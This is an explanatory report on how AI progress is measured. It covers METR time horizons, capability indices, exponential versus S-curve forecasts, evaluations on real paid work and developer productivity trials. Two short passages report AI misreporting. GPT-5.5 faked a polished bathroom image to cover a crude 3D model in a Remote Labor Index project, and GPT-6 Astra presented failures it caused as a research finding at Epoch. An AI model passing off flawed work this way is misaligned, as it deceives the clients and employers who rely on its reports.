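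This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and a model scores 88% on the old one and 50% on the new one. The new benchmark is then two units harder. If an early model scored 50% on the old benchmark and a recent model scores 73% on the new one, the recent model is three units more capable, two because the benchmark is harder and one because it scored 73% rather than 50%. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks in this way.

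On their original scale the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, in roughly a straight line. The public index uses larger numbers. Epoch AI's data insight of September 2026 puts the rise in the best score at about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points would have taken a little over four months at the earlier pace. Within days OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record, as Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

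The index covers more kinds of work than METR's suite, but it reduces performance on them to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse on one that involves images. The mix of tests also changes over time. Benchmark writers aim for questions that current models sometimes get wrong, and many recent ones are about mathematics and programming, which AI companies train their models to do. A rise in the index can therefore reflect a shift in the tests towards the models' strengths as well as a general improvement.

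### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

The index rises in a fairly straight line while time horizons grow exponentially, yet the two agree quite well about the models. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. Their conversion is

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Adding 0.55 to C multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, which is a doubling roughly every four months. The same progress therefore looks steady when measured by C and exponential when measured by the horizon.

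The earthquake magnitude scale works in a similar way. Each extra point means about 32 times as much energy, so earthquakes of magnitude 5, 6 and 7 increase linearly in magnitude but exponentially in energy. AI capability, unlike energy, has no physical unit that would define what "twice as much" means. The index's zero is also arbitrary, so a score of 174 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 87.

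Treating the time horizon as a direct measure of capability leads to strange conclusions. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. If each hour were a unit of capability, the update would have added about seven units, more than the five from all previous AI research.

METR's contractors took up to 18 times as long as its own maintainers, but few people would call the maintainers 18 times as capable. The time someone needs tends to climb steeply as a task approaches the limit of their skill or knowledge. This suggests that a model that gets steadily better at harder tasks will have an exponentially growing time horizon, partly because of how human time varies with difficulty.

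Employers pay for time, which is a good reason to care about the time horizon. If a task that takes twice as long is worth twice as much, a model with twice the horizon can take on jobs worth twice as much, and exponential growth in the horizon matters regardless of what happens to "intelligence". But the model must also succeed often enough that checking and repairing its work does not cancel the gain, and a 50% success rate does not show that.

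The choice of scale affects claims of acceleration even more. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a fixed sample from its own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. By contrast, METR used benchmark scores to estimate a 1.4-fold acceleration across all developers, and the time horizon's doubling time has changed little.

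These figures cover different models and slightly different periods, so they need not agree exactly. They could differ greatly even for identical models, because there is no fixed rule for converting a fall in perplexity into index points. A claim that AI is progressing seven times as fast, or twice as fast, means little unless the scale is specified. If the trends on several scales change at about the same time, that is better evidence that something changed, though it does not show by how much.

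### Other kinds of work, and robots

METR's main series covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025 it compared these with other domains, using existing benchmarks for which it could find or estimate human times. It found similar exponential trends in several domains but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A single horizon for "AI" would hide these differences. Self-driving was improving more slowly than software, so software's growth rate is a poor guide to progress in self-driving.

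In some domains, human time is a bad measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success in understanding videos, and that other researchers later found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A horizon in minutes can still be calculated from such data, but how long a task takes a person does little to predict whether the AI can do it.

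A longer time horizon means something different for driving than for software. A two-hour software task often contains problems that a ten-minute task does not, but a two-hour drive is mostly more of the same driving, so a longer horizon for a car mainly means that it goes longer between failures.

Robotics has no public series comparable to METR's. Creating one would require a fixed set of physical tasks, times for human workers, and outside testers who ran each new generation of robots under the same conditions and published the failures. This is much harder to arrange than a software test. METR can send the same files to any model and can often retest older ones, although it could measure only 14 of its 33 earlier models on the new suite. A robot tester has to obtain the machines, keep the old ones working, and put every object back in place after each attempt. Robots also differ in their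 hands, sensors and strength, so the results depend on the hardware as well as the software.

The time a person takes to do a task would probably be a poor measure of its difficulty for robots too. A person can pick up an unfamiliar object in a second, but this may be one of the hardest things a robot has to do. A more useful measure would be how many hours a robot works between failures on a fixed set of chores in places it has not seen before. If that number doubled at regular intervals for several years, it would be much stronger evidence of exponential improvement than a series of demonstrations on different tasks.

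## Telling an exponential from an S-curve

Even several years of regular doubling would not show that the doubling will continue. Many things that grow exponentially at first, such as bacteria in a dish, turn out to follow an S-curve and level off at a ceiling. The best-known S-curve is the logistic curve.

### Two curves that start together

The two formulas are

exponential: y = y₀ × 2^(t/T)

logistic: y = L / (1 + (L/y₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T))

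Here y₀ is the starting value, t is the time elapsed, L is the ceiling and T is the doubling time. The exponential always doubles in time T, but the logistic curve doubles that fast only while it is far below its ceiling.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. After three years the exponential gives 8. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 gives 100/(1 + 99/8), or about 7.5.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
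|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 506 |

In year 3, all three curves lie within 7% of one another, so someone whose measurements can be off by 10% cannot tell whether the ceiling is 100, 1,000 or nonexistent. By year 10, the highest curve is eleven times the lowest.

A logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls from the start, because it is proportional to 1 − y/L, the share of the ceiling still unused. In the example, the rate has fallen by only 7.5% when the curve reaches 7.5, and by half when it reaches half the ceiling, after about 6.6 years. That halfway mark is the inflection point, where the amount added each year stops rising and starts to fall. By then, an exponential drawn through the early data would be at about twice the logistic curve's value.

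That gap is about the size of the error in one of METR's time horizons, whose confidence intervals often span a factor of two in both directions (METR, 2026). One model at the inflection point of an S-curve could therefore appear to be on an exponential, and it would take several later models to show the difference.

The robotaxi company Waymo has already seen a sustained fall in percentage growth. Such a fall rules out a constant doubling time, but it does not prove that growth will level off, because a quantity that grows as the square of time also slows in percentage terms and never levels off.

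### An S-curve through METR's data

METR fits an exponential to its time horizons for two main reasons. In the data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects the logistic curve, which is S-shaped, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings when only the left-hand side of an S-curve is available. This is a good reason to distrust any particular fitted ceiling, but it is not evidence that there is no ceiling, since an S-curve would also show no visible slowing in its early years.

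*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a February 2026 paper from the University of Pennsylvania, challenged METR's choice. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth had already begun to slow. METR had reported that its own logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future.

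Much of this disagreement probably comes from the scale on which each curve was fitted. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. If their curve gave GPT-2 a horizon of five minutes instead of the true two seconds, it would be wrong by a factor of 150, but the squared error would be only about 25 square minutes. A 10% miss on GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes is about 14 minutes, for a squared error of nearly 190. The earlier years of steady doubling therefore have little effect on their curve, which depends almost entirely on the models of 2024 and 2025.

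Neither scale is wrong, and someone who wants to know how many hours of work a model can take on may care about errors in hours. But using the raw scale discards most of the evidence about whether growth has been exponential.

The recent points look fairly straight when plotted in hours, as they would near the middle of an S-curve, but they also look exponential. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for o3 (1 hour 32 minutes), Grok 4 (1 hour 50 minutes) and GPT-5 (2 hours 17 minutes). GPT-5 was released less than four months after o3. Starting from o3, a seven-month doubling time predicts about 2 hours 13 minutes for GPT-5, four minutes less than METR measured. A straight line and an exponential are nearly the same over so short a period.

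Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential, so the curves typically miss by about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison favours the logistic curve because it has an extra parameter and was the only one of the two fitted to minimise errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

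### The ceiling against later models

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so the fitted inflection date of 6 June 2025 implies a ceiling that can be checked against later models. Interpolating by release date between the measured horizons of o3 and Grok 4 puts the best horizon on that date at about 1 hour 43 minutes. Doubling that gives a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours.

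Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed the ceiling. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, METR published a horizon of about five hours for the model, still using the old task suite. That result had a wide margin of error and could have been a fluke on its own, but Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling.

METR had changed its task suite by then, so the two figures are not quite comparable. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage puts it at a little over five hours, which is also the lower end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6. METR also calculated that Opus 4.6 would score lower, at 7 hours 11 minutes, on the private tasks alone, mainly because they exclude a few public machine-learning problems on which it did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on those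 problems. Even the lower score is above the adjusted ceiling. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon was about a working week, more than seven times the adjusted ceiling.

The single S-curve therefore failed as a forecast. Ge and colleagues had said they were not offering a rigorous forecast and only wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, the more firmly titled version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, still says the inflection point has passed.

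The failure is evidence against a ceiling of a few hours, but not much evidence about higher ones. Anyone can fit a new logistic curve to the latest data, get a higher ceiling, and repeat this when models pass it.

### A product of two S-curves

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which progress has two parts. One is the base model, which developers improve with more data, larger networks and better general training. The other is training in step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The parts multiply:

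horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow a logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much they contribute. For a model without reasoning training, the bracketed term equals 1. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning took over as the source of growth just as improvement in base models was slowing, and the two curves together looked like one exponential.

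Their theorem describes a simpler case, the product of any number of equally steep S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. While all the curves are early in their growth, their growth rates add up, so the product of three grows three times as fast as one alone. After the first levels off, the product grows about twice as fast as one alone, and after the second, about as fast as one. It soon stops growing after the last inflection point. On a logarithmic scale, the line gradually becomes less steep and then goes flat.

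In that simpler case the percentage growth rate can only fall. METR's doubling time has shortened since 2023, so the theorem alone does not describe what happened. In the fitted model, growth can speed up because the 1 in the bracket lets reasoning start from almost nothing and then add new growth. This fits the speed-up that nostalgebraist dates to 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

The theorem also assumes a fixed list of technologies, which guarantees a plateau. Kurzweil starts from the same S-curves but expects growth to continue because he assumes new methods will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues accept that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning occurs, and they leave that question to experts in the field.

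OpenAI's figures for how well its base models predict text bear on the half of the theory that concerns base models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham date the sharp acceleration in those figures to February 2026. The slow progress before then fits the idea that base models were levelling off, but the later speed-up does not. Supporters of the theory could say that a breakthrough started a new S-curve, but they would have to specify in advance what counts as a breakthrough. Otherwise they could explain any continued growth the same way, and no amount of it could refute the theory.

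The two-part model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, so results from before July cannot distinguish between them. In May, shortly before the forecasts diverged, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The later results do allow a rough check. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of about six hours by June 2026. The reasoning part can at most double after its inflection point, and the base part was by then 18 months past its own inflection point, which suggests a plateau near 12 hours. If the base part could still double too, the limit would be 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week exceeds both figures, so the S-curve model probably set its plateau too low. But this check compares hours from different task suites, and Faisal reports that the human times in the newest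 suite are mostly estimates.

No one has yet tested whether growth began to slow in the second half of 2026. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months describes a trend over a longer period, so a slowdown that started in July would barely show in it yet. A proper test would require METR to measure leading models from well before and well after July 2026 on the same set of sufficiently long, reliably timed tasks.

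### Four shapes that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalyzes the data by comparing several growth curves within one statistical model. The model comes from educational testing, where examiners estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here AI models take the place of students, and tasks take the place of questions. A task's difficulty depends on how long it takes people, plus a random amount, because some one-hour tasks are much harder than others.

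Moss then let ability follow four different paths over time. The first is a straight line, which makes the time horizon grow exponentially. In the second, a quadratic, growth keeps accelerating. The third is a power law that can bend either way, and the fourth levels off at a ceiling. All four fitted METR's data about equally well, but they gave very different forecasts:

| Path of ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
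|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

These are average forecasts, each with a wide interval. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, as the simplest equations for an intelligence explosion predict. Fitting it to the data hardly changed the date Moss had assumed beforehand, so METR's series offers almost no evidence for or against such an explosion.

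Someone from METR replied that the other shapes would fit less well if Moss included models back to GPT-2, and guessed that a straight line and a power law that bends slightly upward would fit best. Moss added the older models and found that the scores still differed very little. But the trend now had a visible kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and no single smooth curve fit it well. METR (2026) had similarly found that the points lay slightly further from a straight line when it refitted the whole series with its new suite.

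Moss's scores measure how well each version predicts individual results left out of the fitting. This only weakly tests the shape of the trend, because an AI model's other results still indicate its ability, whatever path ability follows over time. It would be much harder, and more relevant to the future, to leave out all the models from the last year and forecast their results.

Moss also argued that METR overstates the horizon at 80% success about tenfold, because the hardest tasks of a given length lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Two people who work with METR disagreed. One said that METR's method already accounts for most of this effect, and the other had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to rely on a model today, but it hardly affects the shape of the curve. By Moss's own estimate,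 the correction changes the forecasts by little more than a year.

The doubling time is better established than the length of the time horizons or the shape of the curve. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

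### How to test a curve fairly

To compare curves fairly, their supporters have to commit to forecasts before the new data arrive. They first need to agree on a quantity and its scale, such as the 50% time horizon of the best publicly available model on a given date, plotted on a logarithmic scale. Otherwise, each side can later pick the measure that suits it. Naam compared METR's trend with horizons for the companies' own work, which at 80% success were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. A forecast about "the time horizon of AI" could therefore look right or badly wrong, depending on the measure.

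Forecasters also have to name their data source and specify what will happen if it changes or stops working. Cotra made a clear forecast in January 2026. Her median for METR's longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be above 40. Within four months, METR had declared its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so its task suite could no longer confirm even her median. A sensible rule would be to measure several older models on both the old and new tasks and convert the forecast accordingly.

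Forecasters should fix each rival curve's parameters using only data up to an agreed date, and give a range as well as a central figure for each future date. A curve with a sudden change of slope is a reasonable rival. But a flexible enough curve can fit any past data, so whoever proposes a change of slope must either name its date in advance or, if they found it afterwards, treat it as a guess to test on later models.

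Finally, the two sides need a scoring rule. A common one compares how probable the actual result was under each curve. We can apply it to the exponential and the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 from the worked example, assuming each forecast has a standard error of 0.4 in the natural logarithm, or roughly a factor of 1.5. A measured value of 30 in year 5 would be only 1.1 times as probable under the exponential as under the logistic curve. That is almost no evidence for either curve, even though their central forecasts, 32 and 24, look quite different. A value of 120 in year 7 would be about six times as probable under the exponential.

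How large an error to expect depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied this in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), using historical costs for 53 technologies. They put themselves at past dates, forecast from the data available then, and compared the forecasts with what followed. They treated each technology as having a steady exponential trend that random shocks push up or down for good. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error in the logarithm after τ years is proportional to

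√(τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of years of data behind the trend. The first term comes from the shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the slope, since a small error in the slope grows with every year of extrapolation.

With seven years of data, about as many as METR has, the typical error on a log scale is 1.5 times as large two years ahead as one year ahead, and 3.5 times as large seven years ahead. If forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.5 one year ahead, they will be off by a factor of about 1.8 two years ahead and about 4 seven years ahead. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, which may behave differently from AI capability, and their formula assumes that the underlying trend never bends. A forecaster who is unsure of that should allow for larger errors.

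If the horizon is now 40 hours and the exponential doubles every 3.6 months, it predicts about 400 hours a year from now, while an S-curve with a ceiling of 80 hours predicts about 73. One year of reliable measurements would be enough to choose between them, because the gap is far larger than the expected error. With a ceiling of 4,000 hours, the S-curve predicts 370 hours after a year, which is too close to 400 to distinguish. After two years the exponential prediction is about twice as high, which barely exceeds the typical error of a factor of 1.8.

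## Tests on real paid work

METR's time horizons rely mostly on programs that check whether an agent's work gives the right result. Clients and employers expect more, because they have to use the work. Several groups have therefore given AI systems the kind of work people are paid to do and asked experienced people to judge the results. These tests still measure capability, since nobody depends on the output, but they are closer to deployment than ordinary benchmarks.

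### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench tests AI agents on real problems from open-source software. An agent reads a bug report and changes the code, and the project's own tests check whether the fix works. In 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, using both this kind of automatic scoring and human review of the work as a whole. The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but the reviewers found none of it ready to use without changes. Common faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

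In 2026 METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half. They reject some human work too, so METR adjusted for this by having them also review human-written changes that their projects had accepted. But the AI agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to criticism.

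If maintainers always rejected half of the passing changes, a model with a perfect benchmark score would produce usable changes only half the time, and the benchmark could not measure any further improvement.

### Expert comparisons in GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Professionals supplied tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief, and the files needed to do them. Other experts compared the AI's result with a professional's without knowing which was which. *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, reports that grading took about an hour per question. People won narrowly in the first round, and the AI lost more often because of poor formatting or missed instructions than because of factual errors.

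The best model in that round, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These figures count ties as successes, so a score above 50% does not necessarily mean the experts usually preferred the AI's work.

An average also hides large differences between fields. Fortune (2026) reports that an MIT study of workplace tasks found lower success rates in legal and IT jobs than on the text-based tasks of construction and maintenance workers. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. Their test has 206 tasks in areas where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. Their selection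 is reasonable for comparing leading models, but GDPval's is better for estimating how much of the economy's work AI could do.

### The Remote Labor Index

GDPval's tasks are mostly self-contained documents. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on whole freelance projects, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Most of the 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork, along with the original brief, input files and finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

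An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three people compare the two results and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

Manus, the best agent in October 2025, passed 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. GPT-5 passed 1.7%. Judges found 36% of the agents' deliveries incomplete and 18% corrupted or otherwise technically faulty. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mainly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

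The judges agreed with one another 94% of the time, but this shows little about their reliability because nearly all the work failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues checked every success again, which is a better safeguard.

By July 2026 the best score had risen sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results for three newer models:

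| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Fable 5's score represents about 38 projects and has a sampling error of roughly five percentage points either way. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that an earlier figure of 16.1% came from only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the evaluation. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%.

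Part of the rise came from a better setup rather than better models. The agents now had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until the work passed its review or the budget ran out. Customers can use similar setups, so the improvement is real.

Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, and about one in six of its deliveries was accepted. If it spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. Many attempts cost less than the limit, and a client could give the agent only the jobs that suit it. But someone would still have to check every delivery to find the acceptable ones.

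AI judges cannot yet reliably decide whether such work is acceptable. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, then tested it on new ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the share that humans accepted. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so automatic scoring may show which model is better while badly overstating how much usable work it does.

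The projects that took freelancers longest were no harder for the agents than the short ones, so a time horizon would mean little here.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The two models in the title, which lead Epoch's capabilities index, were among the six.

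The study followed a similar one in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research, and experiment design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

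*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. The models did best at coding and data analysis and worst where the task called for judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

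A small increase in how often a model meets each criterion can greatly increase how much of its work is usable. Suppose a piece of work must meet ten criteria, and the model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. If it meets each criterion 65% of the time, only about 1% of its work will meet all ten. At 90% per criterion, that share rises to 35%, and at 99% it reaches 90%. On an all-or-nothing test, steady improvement can therefore look like years of stagnation followed by a sudden rise.

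Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Removing solved tasks keeps the test difficult, but it also lowers the average score and can hide progress. The test has only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation, so the results may not apply to other employers.

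### What 98% reliability means

A system that succeeds at each step 98% of the time will complete 20 independent steps without a failure about 67% of the time (0.98^20). To reach 95%, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.74% of the time, which means cutting its failure rate to about an eighth.

The same arithmetic shows how small gains can produce exponential growth. With a 98% success rate per step, a system has an even chance of completing 34 steps in a row. At 99% it has an even chance of completing 69, and at 99.5% about 138. Each halving of the failure rate doubles the number of steps the system can complete at those odds, although the success rate per step barely changes.

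*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 136 questions and three close variants of each, 544 in all. They kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when a model had to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

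For GPT-6.2 Astra, the score fell from 97.8% to 92.4%. If all 16 answers had been independent, it would have fallen to about 70%. The model did much better because it tended to get the same question either right or wrong every time. It answered 97.5% of the questions correctly on all four tries, almost the same as its 97.8% on a single try, so asking it the same question again would rarely have corrected a wrong answer. Its failures on different versions of a question were much closer to independent. Full independence between versions would have given a score of about 90% (0.975^4), close to the actual 92.4%.

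Longer work breaks the independence assumption in other ways, so the calculation's accuracy depends on what it assumes happens after a mistake. An agent that notices and repairs three-quarters of its mistakes would reduce a 2% per-step failure rate to 0.5%, and its chance of completing 20 steps would rise from 67% to about 90%. But if later steps are harder because the agent has lost track of earlier instructions, the chance could fall below 67%.

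Human raters also made mistakes. They answered 91% of the original questions correctly, even though Kelly and colleagues had discarded those that fewer than three of four raters solved. The raters did not have to answer the variants or repeat their answers, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. People found the visual questions easiest, but errors in visual perception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. This weakness may help explain why agents struggle with the Remote Labor Index, where many projects require them to look at a drawing or video and notice what is wrong.

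Reliability is improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra failed the 16-answer test on 16.6% of the question groups, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, failed on 7.6%. Claude Fable 5.1 failed on 50.3% and its successor on 26.3%. Kelly and colleagues finished choosing the questions before any of these models came out, so they did not choose questions to make the older versions look worse.

### How far real work trails behind benchmarks

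For measuring the delay, a score on real work counts as strong if judges accept at least half of the work as equal to a professional's or, in Epoch's evaluation, if the model meets the employee standard.

| Strong score on an earlier test | Strong score on real work | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 86% on MMLU, March 2023 | GPT-5.2, 71% on GDPval, December 2025 | 2 years 9 months |
| GPT-5.2, 71% on GDPval, December 2025 | None on the Remote Labor Index by July 2026 | More than 7 months |
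| GPT-6 Astra, 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, September 2026 | None at Epoch by November 2026 | More than 2 months |

The last score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems and is one of the hardest ordinary benchmarks. The same model scored near the maximum on it but met only 65% of Epoch's criteria a month later.

Only the first delay in the table is complete, so the table cannot show whether delays are shrinking. The other two are shorter because they started later. The length of a delay also depends on the benchmark chosen as its starting point, and MMLU tests general knowledge and was not designed to predict office work. For code, METR's study measured a gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers, but not how long that gap will take to close.

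GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 71% of GDPval comparisons but in only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. Both tests count ties as successes, so the difference comes mainly from the kind of work and how strictly the judges assessed it.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index doubled about every three months between October 2025 and July 2026, but it cannot keep doubling because three more doublings would take it past 100%. A logistic curve through the first and latest scores, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches 50% in early 2027, which would put the index a little over a year behind GDPval. This forecast rests on only two scores, and better agent software caused part of the rise between them, so a much later date would not be surprising. If the best score is still below 30% in mid-2027, the forecast will have been wrong.

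### Context, clients and liability

All these tests use tasks that someone has already defined. One Useful Thing points out that GDPval measures tasks, while a job consists of many different tasks. A professor, for example, teaches, does research, fills out reports and supports students. An employee also has to notice which task needs doing and remember why a colleague rejected last month's version.

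Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking with a client or working in a team. This probably makes the Remote Labor Index easier than freelance work in general, because clients often discover what they want only after seeing a draft. But it also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because they cannot ask about an unclear brief or fix a fault the client points out. The index also leaves out back-end software development, which judges could not easily assess on its web platform, and coding is one of the things AI does best. Some of these effects raise the score and others lower it, and nobody has measured which are larger.

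No one in these tests bears the consequences of a mistake. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered reports to government clients in Australia and Canada that turned out to be full of fabrications. Fortune cites them as an example of the trouble companies have had automating work. A judge who rejects a bad report in a test loses a few minutes, but a firm that sells one can lose the client. Firms may therefore keep paying people to check the work even after a model has matched professionals in blind comparisons.

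## Trials and records from software teams

Programmers took up AI tools earlier than people in most other professions, and their work leaves detailed records. Software is therefore the best place to check whether more capable AI leads to more output. Randomised trials isolate the effect of AI well but tend to be small. Records from companies and code-hosting sites cover far more people but are harder to interpret.

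### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers did 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

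The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI than without it.

The 95% interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. The result applies to people who knew their code unusually well and used tools that are now long out of date. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that the models had improved so much since February 2025 that a slowdown was much harder to believe. The gap between what developers believed and what the study measured is still relevant, because companies often rely on their staff's estimates of how much AI helps.

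### Why the second trial was hard to interpret

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

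The bigger problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Participants had to submit each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it, and 30% to 50% said they were holding some tasks back. One told METR they avoided problems that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

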